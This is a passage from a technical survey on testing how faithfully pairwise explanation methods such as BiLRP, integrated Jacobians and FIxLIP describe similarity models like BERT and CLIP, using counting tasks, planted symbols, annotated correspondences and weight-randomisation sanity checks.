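| Pair | True map | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 and 7 | 1 | 4 |
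| 7 and 5 | 0 | 2 |

The numerator is 4. The square roots are 1 for the true map and √(4 + 1 + 16 + 4) = 5 for the explanation, so the cosine similarity is 0.8. The explanation sums to 7 although the score is 1, but this doesn't affect the result because cosine similarity ignores scale. An uninformative map with the same value for all four pairs would get 0.5 rather than 0.

Eberle and colleagues compared BiLRP with three baselines:

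| Method | Value for each pair of input numbers | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (xᵢ x′ⱼ)² | 0.31 |
| Curvature | Square of the second derivative | 0.30 |
| Hessian × Product | xᵢ x′ⱼ times the second derivative | 0.77 |
| BiLRP, γ = 0.09 | Relevance propagated back through the layers | 0.89 |

For comparison, a uniform 6 × 6 map has an ACS of √k / 6 when there are k matches. Random digits produce 3.6 matches on average if position doesn't matter, so its ACS would be about 0.3. Saliency and Curvature are therefore no better than giving every pair the same value.

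Saliency only multiplies one heatmap by another. Curvature uses the network but leaves out the values of the inputs, so with a linear encoder it would give the same map for every pair of sequences.

Hessian × Product found the matches more accurately but also assigned negative values to some pairs that should have had none. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 reduced these errors considerably. Since setting γ to 0 makes BiLRP identical to Hessian × Product in this network, the whole improvement from 0.77 to 0.89 comes from changing γ. The best γ was small but not zero. Eberle and colleagues could determine this only because they knew the true map, which is not available for a real encoder.

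### Counting shared nouns

Vasileiou and Eberle designed a similar task for text. They fine-tuned BERT on STSb sentence pairs to predict how many nouns and proper nouns the two sentences have in common. A final layer averaged the token vectors into one embedding, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. The true map contains only pairs that match a noun with the same noun in the other sentence.

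| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true counts | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mean squared error | 0.21 | 0.87 |

BiLRP reached an ACS of 0.81, against 0.67 for the token embeddings and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. The embeddings mainly linked identical words, whether or not they were nouns. Hessian × Product was much more selective for nouns but scored lower overall because it assigned many negative values.

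The embeddings' score shows how well simple word matching can do. "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" contain seven pairs of identical words, because each "a" in one sentence matches both in the other. Only "man" with "man" belongs in the true map. A map with 1 for all seven pairs and 0 elsewhere would have a cosine similarity of 1/√7, or 0.38. In general, such a map scores the square root of the fraction of identical pairs that are nouns. If 45% of the pairs were nouns, it would score 0.67 without using anything the model had learned about nouns. BiLRP's 0.81 improves on this, but by less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

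The two experiments also used different versions of BiLRP. The digit experiment depended on a positive γ. Vasileiou and Eberle used special rules for attention, layer normalisation and GELU in BERT, and a rule equivalent to γ = 0 in its other layers. The noun result therefore doesn't confirm the benefit of a positive γ, and the digit result isn't evidence about the rules for attention.

### Equal outputs and different explanations

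Eberle and colleagues argue that the network and the counting program become "exact functional copies" after training, so they should have the same explanations. This does not follow for every explanation method, because many also depend on inputs that never occur or on how the network computes its output.

Suppose a feature x is always 0 or 1. One encoder returns x and another returns max(0, 2x − 1), so they agree on every valid input. The second input of the similarity model has a single feature with the value 1, and its encoder returns that value unchanged. For x = 1, both models give a score of 1, but several methods treat them differently:

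| | Encoder returns x | Encoder returns max(0, 2x − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian × Product | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Jacobians with reference 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop in score when 0.5 replaces x | 0.5 | 1 |

Hessian × Product uses the slope at x = 1, and the fill-in test uses the output at 0.5. Training on zeros and ones determines neither. The digit network has the same problem, since its training data contain only ten possible vectors at each position. Two networks could give the same output for every pair of digit sequences and still give different outputs for a blank position or a vector halfway between two digits.

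Even agreement on every possible input may not be enough. For non-negative features, the formula

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂)

always equals x₁, so x₂ has no influence on the result. A network that computes the formula literally still has a path from x₂ to the output, and the path's effects cancel. The table shows BiLRP's values for pairing x₁ and x₂ with the single feature in the other input, when all three features are 1.

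| γ | Pair with x₁ | Pair with x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A network that returned x₁ would give 1 and 0 for every γ. The error arises because γ strengthens the positive path and leaves the negative one unchanged, so the relevance of x₂ no longer cancels. This may be one reason a small γ worked best on the digits. A small γ reduces spurious negative values, but a large one can also remove negative values that belong in a correct map.

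Transformers have related problems. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, a version of LRP that splits relevance equally between two numbers that a network multiplies. The paper gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three inputs get relevance values of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The output is 24 in both cases, and setting any input to zero lowers it by 24.

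This example does not apply directly to the noun model, because Vasileiou and Eberle treat attention weights as constants instead of splitting relevance equally. You et al. found that explanations computed with constant attention weights matched the effect of removing single words from BERT's input better than AttnLRP explanations did. This gives the rule some support, but only for first-order explanations.

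A tester can define a pair's value by replacing digits with other digits instead of blanks. The mixed difference of the scores before and after the replacement then depends only on valid inputs, so two exact copies, which agree on those inputs, must have the same value for the pair. If the replacement digits are random, the average value is 0.9 for a matching pair and −0.1 for any other, because a random digit matches one time in ten.

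With four matches, this map has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true map of zeros and ones. A method could therefore perfectly describe the effect of replacing digits and still score below 1. It can score 1 only if it treats an absent digit as one that matches nothing, and the network never received such an input.

The noun model does not follow its rule exactly. Its mean squared error of 0.87 on the test sentences corresponds to a typical error of about 0.93, or nearly one noun. A model that partly counted other shared words could also have a high rank correlation, since sentences with more words in common tend to share more nouns. If a map for such a model linked two verbs, it might lose points for describing the model correctly.

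Vasileiou and Eberle compare the explanations with the true map to check that the model relies on the expected pairs and to evaluate the explanations themselves. High agreement supports both the model and the explanations, because a wrong explanation of a wrong model would be unlikely to match the rule by chance. Low agreement does not show which of them is wrong.

Before computing any explanations, a tester could check how closely the model follows its rule by replacing words in many sentence pairs. In the harp and keyboard sentences, the tester could replace "man" with "dog" in the first sentence only, then with "child" in the second only, and then make both changes at once. If the model counts nouns, the mixed difference is 1. Repeating these steps for "playing", with two different verbs, should give 0.

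### What a counting task says about a large encoder

There is little reason to trust a method on a large encoder if it fails on six digits. Saliency, for instance, fails because its formula doesn't use the network at all. Success on the digits is less likely than failure to carry over to a large encoder.

One reason is that the digit network has only two hidden layers, while BERT-base has twelve much more complicated ones and an embedding of 768 numbers. Derivatives are noisier in deep networks, so weaknesses of gradient-based methods may not show up in a shallow one. In that respect, the digit task may understate BiLRP's advantage over Hessian × Product.

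The best settings may not transfer to other networks. For the image network VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues used values of γ that fell from 0.5 in the early layers to 0 in the last ones, instead of 0.09. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested LRP on image classifiers by placing four photographs in a grid and measuring how much of the relevance for a class fell on the right photograph. They got poor results with values of γ up to 0.01, especially when they traced relevance back to the pixels, and good results with larger values. Their test measures how well LRP locates the right photograph, so it doesn't establish which γ is most faithful. But it shows that a setting chosen on one small network needs to be checked again on another.

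The counting tasks also contain no pair that lowers the score. A real similarity model may reduce the score when two features conflict, and a good map should show that conflict as a negative entry. In the digit task, every negative entry is an error, so the task favours a method that gives extra weight to positive connections.

A modified task could test this, with the program adding 1 for each pair of equal digits and subtracting 1 for each pair that sums to 9, such as 3 and 6. A single shared encoder can represent this rule exactly as a dot product. The true map would have both positive and negative entries, so a method that suppressed negative values would do badly.

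Both tasks also test only matches between identical items. Vasileiou and Eberle acknowledge that their task does not cover the complexity of real meaning. Matching "man" with "man" doesn't test whether a method can find a connection between "harp" and "keyboard", or a match that depends on several words at once.

### Planting an artefact in both inputs

A tester can plant an artefact to test a large encoder on ordinary photographs or text. The tester adds a small symbol to some training images and fine-tunes the model to score two images higher when both contain the symbol, whatever else they show. For a new pair of photographs that both contain the symbol, the correct map should strongly link the two copies.

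This is true only if the model learned to match the symbol. It might instead have learned to raise the score whenever the symbol appears in either image, which requires no link. The table shows invented scores for two models that a tester could not tell apart by removing the symbol from both images at once.

| Images with the symbol | Model that matches symbols | Model that reacts to each symbol separately |
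|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First only | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Second only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mixed difference | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Removing the symbol from both images lowers the similarity score by 0.55 in both models. In the first model, 0.40 of this drop comes from the interaction between the two symbols. In the second, the whole drop is the sum of each symbol's separate effect, so a map that linked the symbols would be wrong.

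The check needs no fill-in value, because the tester has the original photographs without the symbol. It also gives a number to compare with the map. If the explanation measures relevance against those photographs, its entries for the two symbols should sum to about 0.40 in the first model.

Several precautions would make the test more demanding:

- *Varying the position.* The symbol should appear in different places in the two images, so that a method cannot find the link just by pairing the same locations.
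- *Using dissimilar photographs.* If two photographs already have a cosine close to 1, the symbol can hardly raise it further.
- *Adding a decoy.* A second symbol can appear equally often in similar and dissimilar training pairs, so that the model has no reason to use it. The tester should confirm that its mixed difference is close to zero. A method that gives it much relevance is probably reacting to conspicuous objects.

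A tester could check whether a map pairs the right parts by planting two symbols that both affect the score. Suppose the model learns that stars match stars and triangles match triangles, with equal strength, and the tester puts both symbols in both images. A map that linked each star to the other image's triangle would make the same mistake as map B in the dog-and-ball example, and the tester could see the mistake in the map's individual entries.

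In this test, the right answer is known only for the planted symbols. A bold symbol may be easier to trace through the network than the subtler features the encoder normally uses. Fine-tuning also produces a slightly different model from the one the tester wanted to explain. Varying the symbol's size and contrast would show how small or faint it can be before a method stops finding it.

### Disconnecting parts of the input

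A tester can build a model so that only certain pairs can affect its output, instead of training it to use those pairs. Rao and colleagues did this for image classifiers with a test called DiFull ("fully disconnected"). They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, ran each one separately through the main part of the network, and gave each its own classification output. A photograph therefore cannot influence the other three outputs.

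Unlike masking, this leaves no traces of a fill-in, because all four photographs remain visible and there is no connection to use. The measure is the fraction of positive relevance that falls on the photograph whose output the tester is explaining. A perfect method scores 1, and one that spreads relevance evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

Rao and colleagues used photographs that the classifiers recognised with at least 99% confidence and produced 2,000 explanations per method. They put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners so that a method would mark both if it merely highlighted anything typical of a class.

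Grad-CAM could not distinguish the photograph that influenced the output from the one that did not, because it averages gradients over all locations before using them. Methods that use the gradient at each input pixel were almost perfect, because the gradient is zero wherever a pixel has no connection to the output. Covering one small region at a time also worked well. RISE did poorly because its random masks often cover parts of several photographs together, so pixels without influence receive relevance along with the others.

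Rao and colleagues call a good result on DiFull necessary but not sufficient. The test does not check where the relevance falls within the right photograph, and the gradient methods that scored almost perfectly also gave noisy maps. They added a version in which each output can receive some information from neighbouring photographs, to address the objection that DiFull is unlike a normal network, and the results were similar.

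Eberle and colleagues came close to building a model whose correct pairs are known when they compared scanned tables from historical astronomy books. In their model, a small trained network detects the digits 0 to 9. Fixed layers then count how often each combination of two adjacent digits, from 00 to 99, occurs and return the 100 counts as the embedding. Only combinations that occur in both tables can increase the dot product, so apart from errors in digit detection, an explanation that links "12" in one table to "34" in the other would be wrong.

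BiLRP linked corresponding digits in two matching tables, even when the digits were in different places. Eberle and colleagues inspected the map for a single pair of tables and used this result to argue that the model worked as intended. The same model could be used to test explanations by measuring how much relevance falls on impossible pairs across many tables.

*A proposal for pairwise DiFull.* DiFull could be adapted to similarity models by splitting each input into a left and a right half and encoding the halves separately. The score would be

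y = φ(x_L) · φ(x′_L) + φ(x_R) · φ(x′_R)

where L and R mark the two halves. This is still an ordinary dot product, because one can join the embeddings of the two halves into a single longer one. Methods for explaining similarity models can therefore run on it unchanged. Every entry of R that joins a left half to a right half should be zero.

The tester could measure the fraction of the map's total absolute relevance that falls on permitted pairs. Absolute values are better than positive values alone because negative relevance on an impossible pair is just as wrong as positive relevance. A uniform map would score 0.5 if all four halves had the same number of features.

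Swapping the connections would make the test stricter:

y = φ(x_L) · φ(x′_R) + φ(x_R) · φ(x′_L)

If the same photograph fills all four halves, the score is the same with either set of connections. The two correct maps also have the same row and column sums and differ only in their pairs. A method that matches similar-looking regions without regard to the model would return the same map for both sets of connections, so at least one map would be wrong.

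The design also gives the correct total for each permitted pair of halves. For a method that conserves the score, the entries joining the two left halves in the first version should sum to φ(x_L) · φ(x′_L). For integrated Jacobians, they should sum to the corresponding difference from the references. Checking these totals would catch a map that assigned no relevance to impossible pairs but gave one half far too much.

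The model should use the dot product or scale each half's embedding to length one separately, because with ordinary cosine similarity the impossible pairs would no longer be impossible. A transformer would also need to encode the halves in separate runs, because attention would otherwise mix them.

Hessian × Product, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP would pass this test automatically. The first two multiply derivatives that are zero for disconnected pairs, and BiLRP propagates relevance along paths that don't exist for those pairs. A failure by any of these methods would probably indicate a programming error. The test would be more informative for methods that estimate R from random masks, such as InteractionLIME, because using too few masks could leave relevance on disconnected pairs by chance.

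The tester could make the test harder for BiLRP by adding connections whose effects cancel exactly, as in the earlier formula with x₁ and x₂. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a classifier in an equivalent form can make LRP give high relevance to pixels with no influence. In the pairwise version, the impossible pairs would still have no effect on the score, but BiLRP with a positive γ could give them relevance.

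## Comparison with annotated correspondences

Ordinary photographs and captions have no known true map, but people can mark which parts correspond, such as the dogs in two photographs, or the word "dog" and the region that shows it. A tester can then check whether R links the same parts, without masking or a specially built model. However, agreement with human marks measures plausibility, and it is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the marked parts.

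### From a map to a predicted match

The tester selects a region in the first input and sums its rows of R, as in the test that keeps an object and its counterpart. This gives a heatmap of the second input for that region alone, so the comparison can distinguish maps with the same row and column sums.

Published tests use several measures of agreement with the annotated region:

- *Pointing accuracy* is the fraction of cases in which the location with the highest value lies inside the region.
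- *Pointing energy* is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the region.
- *Overlap* compares the region with an equally large area made up of the highest-valued locations. It divides the area the two have in common by the area they cover together, which is called intersection over union.

A faithful map can score well on some of these measures and poorly on others. Suppose a model recognises dogs only by their heads, and the head takes up a fifth of the dog's area. A faithful map then has perfect pointing accuracy and energy. To measure overlap, the tester selects an area of the map as large as the dog, so four fifths of the selection has to be locations with no relevance. If these all lie outside the dog, the overlap is 0.11.

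### Projecting an object's outline

Hamilton and colleagues took the regions that they kept visible in their perturbation test and measured how much each one overlapped with the outline of the same class in the second photograph. The table gives the mean overlap on Pascal VOC.

| Encoder | SBSM | SAM | IG SAM | Kernel SAM | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
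| MoCo v2 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| VGG11 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On ResNet-50, SAM has the highest overlap score, 0.69 against 0.67 for LIME, although LIME does best on the perturbation test. Both tests use the same regions, so the reversal must come from the difference in what they measure. LIME's regions cover slightly less of the annotated object but preserve more of the similarity score. This may be because the encoder relies partly on the background or because LIME's superpixels leave an image that disturbs the encoder less, but the overlap scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

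The differences among the top methods are also small and unstable. On ResNet-50 with MS COCO photographs, IG SAM leads with 0.65, followed by SAM with 0.63 and LIME with 0.62.

How good these scores are depends on whether the mean includes the background as a second class, as it often does in segmentation. If it does, a randomly placed region would score about 0.39 for an object that fills a fifth of the image, and SBSM's 0.55 would be a modest result. If the mean covers only the object, the random score would be about 0.11.

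The outlines mark classes, so the test doesn't check which part of one dog matches which part of the other. A map that linked every head to a tail could still get a perfect score.

Hamilton and colleagues say that overlap does not directly measure the quality of an explanation. They report overlap for people who want to transfer labels from an annotated image to a new one. For that purpose, a map that finds the whole object is useful whether or not it is faithful.

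### Finding the object that a word names

Moeller and colleagues tested whether maps for CLIP link a word in a caption to the right part of the image. They used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from MS COCO, 8,000 from Flickr30k and 500 from HNC, a dataset with captions generated from templates. All three datasets include bounding boxes for objects. They tested an object only if the image contained no others of its class and its box was larger than one patch.

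For each object, they added up the relevance of the words that name it and compared the resulting heatmap with the object's box. The table gives the median pointing energy and the pointing accuracy for OpenAI's CLIP, in percent. ITSM is a simple baseline that multiplies each word's embedding by each patch's embedding, using embeddings from either the output or a hidden layer.

| Method | COCO, energy | COCO, accuracy | Flickr30k, energy | Flickr30k, accuracy |
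|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 72.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 72.1 |
| Interaction-CAM | 38.6 | 54.6 | 33.5 | 51.4 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 29.8 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 37.4 |
| InteractionLIME | 27.9 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
| ITSM, output | 18.1 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 23.3 |

An evenly spread map would have a pointing energy equal to the fraction of the image that the box covers. The main comparison omits this fraction, so readers can't easily tell which of the weaker methods score above chance.

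Integrated Jacobians' lead is still too large to dismiss. The method does not use the boxes, so any information in its map about where a sheep is must come from CLIP. This is good evidence that the map reflects something CLIP computes. It is weaker evidence about how much each pair contributes to the similarity score, because an encoder may contain information about an object's location that hardly affects the score.

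The results also depend heavily on the model. With the same explanation method, the median energy on MS COCO was 49.4% for the CLIP model trained on LAION and 71.1% after Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned that model on captions from the dataset.

Average energy varied even more between classes, from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards in this model before fine-tuning. The model may recognise snowboards by the snow around them, or the map may miss the board even though the model uses it. Moeller and colleagues use the same measure to rank explanation methods and to judge how well CLIP models link words to objects, but a low value alone cannot show whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

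They also looked at objects with an energy below 0.2, which gave about 200 image-caption pairs for each of three models. About half of these pairs showed scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices. The others involved relevance that extended past the edge of a box, partly hidden objects, misidentified objects and unusual scenes. Training on whole captions does little to make a model separate a baseball bat from the rest of a baseball field, so many of the low-scoring explanations may be faithful.

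Moeller and colleagues used images that contain at least two different objects, each named in the caption. An image with one prominent object would be an easier test, because a heatmap for one word would mark the same place as a heatmap for the whole caption. For each image, they computed the relevance between each name and each object's bounding box. The relevance between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The relevance between a name and another object was negative in 65.6% of cases before fine-tuning and 70.1% after.

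This test comes closest to the dog-and-ball example, since map B would fail it completely. Moeller and colleagues interpret the negative values as evidence that CLIP penalises mismatches, but an annotator's boxes only show that two things are different, not whether the model lowers the score for the combination or ignores it.

### Four pictures in one image

Baniecki and colleagues combine four ImageNet photographs into one image instead of using natural scenes. The caption names one to four of the objects, for example a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball. They built ten such combinations from ten classes, with 50 images for each, and call their measure *pointing game recognition*.

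For each word k, let P be the sum of the positive values and N the sum of the absolute negative values. The label "in" marks patches of the photograph that the word names, and "out" marks all other patches. The score is

Σₖ (P_in,k + N_out,k) / Σₖ (P_in,k + N_in,k + P_out,k + N_out,k)

The numerator counts positive relevance in the correct photograph and negative relevance in the others. The denominator is the total absolute relevance between words and patches. The following invented values for the word "banana" show the effect of counting both positive and negative relevance.

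| Map for "banana" | Banana | Cat | Tractor | Ball | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches negative | 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1.00 |
| Mismatches positive | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Even and positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Even and negative | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.75 |

The first two maps give the banana the same value and differ only in the signs of the mismatches. The second map scores much lower than the first, even though it is correct if the model adds a little similarity for each mismatch.

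Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random baseline, which is right for an evenly spread positive map. Equal values with random signs would score 0.5 on average, because half of the values in each photograph would have the desired sign. An even map of negative values scores 0.75, because negative values are desirable in three of the four photographs. The measure therefore favours negative values, even though neither of the last two maps contains information about which photograph shows the banana.

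The table gives the published scores for the smaller CLIP model. GAME, Grad-ECLIP and the Shapley values in the third row are first-order methods. The last row is a calculation explained below.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
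| Integrated Jacobians (XCLIP) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Highest possible score for a positive heatmap used for every word | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The formula requires a value for each pair of a word and a patch, which a first-order method doesn't provide. Baniecki and colleagues say that they set the pair values of such methods to zero, but the formula would then divide zero by zero. They do not explain in their appendix how they obtained the published scores for the heatmaps.

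A natural solution is to use the same image heatmap for every word. If all its values are positive and the caption names n objects, the score cannot exceed 1/n, because each patch is correct for at most one word. With four objects, every such heatmap scores exactly 0.25, regardless of its quality.

The scores of GAME and Grad-ECLIP follow this limit closely, which suggests a conversion of this kind. Negative values can raise the score above the limit. With four objects, a negative patch counts as correct for three of the four words, so the score is

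1/4 + q/2

where q is the negative share of the heatmap's absolute relevance. A share of 6% would give 0.28 and a share of 24% would give 0.37, the score of the Shapley values.

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that first-order methods fail a sanity check. They are right that a single heatmap cannot show which word belongs to which object, but this follows from the explanation's format. The scores add no information about whether Grad-ECLIP or GAME heatmaps are faithful.

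Among the second-order methods, integrated Jacobians do best when the caption names two or more objects, although they did poorly at predicting the scores of masked pairs. This test uses only the entries that join a word to a patch, so the method is not penalized for omitting main effects. The result supports the earlier suggestion that the method may identify pairs better than it predicts scores.

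Part of its lead over FIxLIP could still come from negative values. A tester could check this by reporting the share of positive relevance inside the correct photograph and the share of negative relevance outside it. A map that spreads relevance evenly would score 0.25 on the first and 0.75 on the second, regardless of the signs of its values.

The combined image has some advantages over a box. The whole photograph counts as correct, so a map is not penalised for linking "plane" to the sky around the plane. The combined image also mixes objects that rarely appear together. However, the smaller CLIP model divides the image into 7 × 7 patches. If the four photographs are equally large, the 13 patches in the middle row and column each contain parts of more than one photograph.

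Baniecki and colleagues also use the test to compare models. With one object named, FIxLIP scored 0.90 on SigLIP-2, a newer image-text model, and 0.83 on CLIP. They take this to mean that SigLIP-2 can be explained more faithfully. The higher score could also mean that SigLIP-2 is better at telling the objects apart. Fine-tuning similarly raised the scores in the tests with boxes.

### Keypoints, warped images and sentence chunks

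Outlines and boxes only test whether a map finds the right object, but finer annotations could test smaller parts. Keypoints, for example, mark the same spot, such as the left eye, in two photographs of different animals. If the second image is a shifted or rotated copy of the first, no annotator is needed because the tester can calculate where each location has moved. For text, people can divide two sentences into short chunks and mark which chunks have the same meaning.

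Such tests are more demanding, but they assume that a feature's strongest partner in R should be its counterpart. This is not true even for a linear encoder. Comparing "dogs chase cats" with itself, using the word vectors from the first example, gives this map:

| | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| chase | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cats | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Every word has an identical counterpart, and the map is exactly correct. But the strongest partner of "cats" is "dogs", because the vector for "dogs" points in the same direction and is twice as long. A test that checks whether each word's strongest partner is its identical counterpart would wrongly count this as an error.

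An entry of R measures how much a pair adds to the score, which depends on how well the two features match and how strongly each one affects its embedding. When the two inputs are identical, dividing each entry by the square root of Rᵢᵢ Rⱼⱼ removes the effect of strength. "Cats" then has a value of 1 with both "cats" and "dogs", because this model gives both words the same direction. In a large encoder, many locations on a plain wall or a lawn would probably be as interchangeable, so a keypoint test should use distinctive spots.

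A warped copy also tests whether the model's score depends on exact positions. If the model gives the original and the copy nearly the same embedding, the score doesn't depend on them. We know where each patch is, but we still don't know which patches the model matches to produce the score.

### When the model relies on something else

The main objection to all these tests is that if a model uses the wrong cue, a faithful map of it must disagree with the annotation. On the watermarked photographs, a method that always marked the horses would score highest, even though the model relies on the watermark.

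Baniecki and colleagues found a possible real case, in which FIxLIP's strongest link for one image and caption joined the text token "doll" to a patch containing the written word "dollar". They comment that the model may be right for the wrong reasons. A test with a box around the doll would count this link as an error in the explanation. If CLIP really matched the two strings of letters, the test would penalise FIxLIP for revealing a real flaw in the model.

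Sammani and colleagues avoid localisation tests for a related reason. They argue that a classifier must locate an object to recognise it, while a contrastive model, which learns from pairs of matching and non-matching inputs, only has to learn similarity. They add that explanations of such models very rarely cover the whole object in both images, and they expect the maps to link meaningful parts instead.

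The first half of this argument overstates how much classifiers rely on the object itself, since they can also recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. The observation about explanations is partly circular, because it relies on maps whose faithfulness is in question. But the argument is correct in its central point that training a model to recognise two altered versions of a photograph does nothing to make it use the whole object. The objection to overlap is therefore stronger than the objection to pointing accuracy, which only requires the most relevant location to be on the object.

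It is also weaker for CLIP than for the image models that Sammani and colleagues studied. Captions name objects, so training on them encourages CLIP to connect words with those objects. This makes the annotator's expectation more reasonable, but the snowboard example shows why a tester still has to check it.

### Checking that the model uses the object

Annotations are informative about faithfulness if a separate test has shown that the model relies on the annotated object. Moeller and colleagues took a step toward such a test by replacing one object in a caption with a different but plausible one. This replacement needs no fill-in value because the new caption is ordinary text.

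The similarity score fell for 95.2% of the altered captions in a small hand-made set from MS COCO and for 89.1% of those from HNC. The new word also had lower relevance to the object's box than the original word did in 95.2% of the COCO cases, but in only 74.1% of the HNC cases.

In at least 15% of the HNC pairs, then, the model's score fell but the relevance in the box did not. Either the model used something outside the box to detect the error, or the map was wrong. Replacing a word cannot show which of these happened, because it measures the word's total effect on the score, not which part of the image the word matches.

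A tester can find out by changing the image as well. Suppose a photograph shows a snowboard on a slope, and the tester replaces "snowboard" in the caption with the neutral word "thing". The scores in this table are invented.

| Image | Score with "snowboard" | Score with "thing" | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Board hidden | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Slope hidden | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

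Hiding the board reduces the word's effect by 0.04, and hiding the slope reduces it by 0.14. These mixed differences between the word and the two regions add up to the word's whole effect here, so a faithful map that uses the same replacements should place 22% of the word's relevance on the board. A map that placed 90% there would score much better in a test with boxes but would be wrong about this model.

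This proposed procedure uses the annotation to group the patches and the model's output to determine how much relevance each group should have. However, hiding the slope removes most of the image, so the problems with fill-in values return. If hiding the board had removed nearly the whole effect, the usual comparison with the box would have been justified for this image.

If the test set contained only such confirmed cases, an object detector trained on human-drawn boxes could get a nearly perfect score by finding the named object every time, without using CLIP at all. The test set therefore also needs cases in which the model demonstrably relies on something else, such as a planted symbol. A faithful method should identify what the model relies on in both kinds of case.

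### Comparison with human gaze

People's eye movements are another human reference. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* compares maps for CLIP with a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide, in which participants looked at a scene while listening to a sentence. After "the boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake, the only edible object, before hearing the word "cake". This preference was weaker after "the boy will move", which fits several objects.

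The comparison uses the 18 images from that experiment and four CLIP models. It sums the relevance of the words heard so far in a map computed with integrated Jacobians, then subtracts the average relevance on the other objects from the relevance on the target object. Before the target was named, a verb such as "eat" increased this difference by 0.27 more than a verb such as "move". After the target was named, the effects of the two kinds of verb differed by 0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero.

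The maps thus reproduce the direction of the human result, although CLIP was not trained to predict where people look. The agreement is evidence of plausibility, and it could also reflect an association between eating and cakes that CLIP learned from captions. But people and CLIP could arrive at the same preference in different ways, and the test does not show whether the link between "eat" and the cake affects CLIP's score. Hiding the cake and changing the verb would test that directly.

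Some choices in the analysis also favour agreement with people. It sets negative relevance to zero, since this worked best among the normalisation methods tried. It also excludes a fifth CLIP model because its map gave the target negative relevance as soon as the verb appeared. The paper treats this as a fault in the model or the software and leaves the cause to future work. Excluding the model is reasonable for modelling human gaze, but a test of faithfulness would have to include it until someone had checked whether the target really lowered the model's score.

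## Sanity checks that change the model or the partner input

A sanity check changes something that should affect an explanation and measures whether the explanation changes too. It needs no human annotations, although Baniecki and colleagues also call their pointing game a sanity check. The best-known sanity check replaces a model's trained weights with random numbers. For a similarity model, a tester can also keep the weights and change the partner input, which is the other input in the comparison.

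### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the check for image classifiers. Their main version starts at the output and works back towards the input:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image with the trained classifier.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Recompute the heatmap and measure how similar it is to the original.
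4. Randomise the next layer as well, and continue until the whole network is random.

Another version of the test randomised a single layer and left the others trained. A heatmap that stays the same through all of these randomisations can't depend on anything the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, with random values in 17 stages. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

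For Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the values when comparing heatmaps. The rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs, but it stayed high when they ignored them, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the shapes in the image show through even when the weights are random.

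*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports a similar outline of a bird in LRP heatmaps of a partly randomised network. BiLRP multiplies LRP heatmaps of two inputs, so its maps may also retain shapes from the images, but this is an inference.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. A similar check for a dual encoder would shuffle the captions among the images before training. This would take a lot of compute for a model as large as CLIP but would be feasible for a small one.

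### Noise and surviving structure

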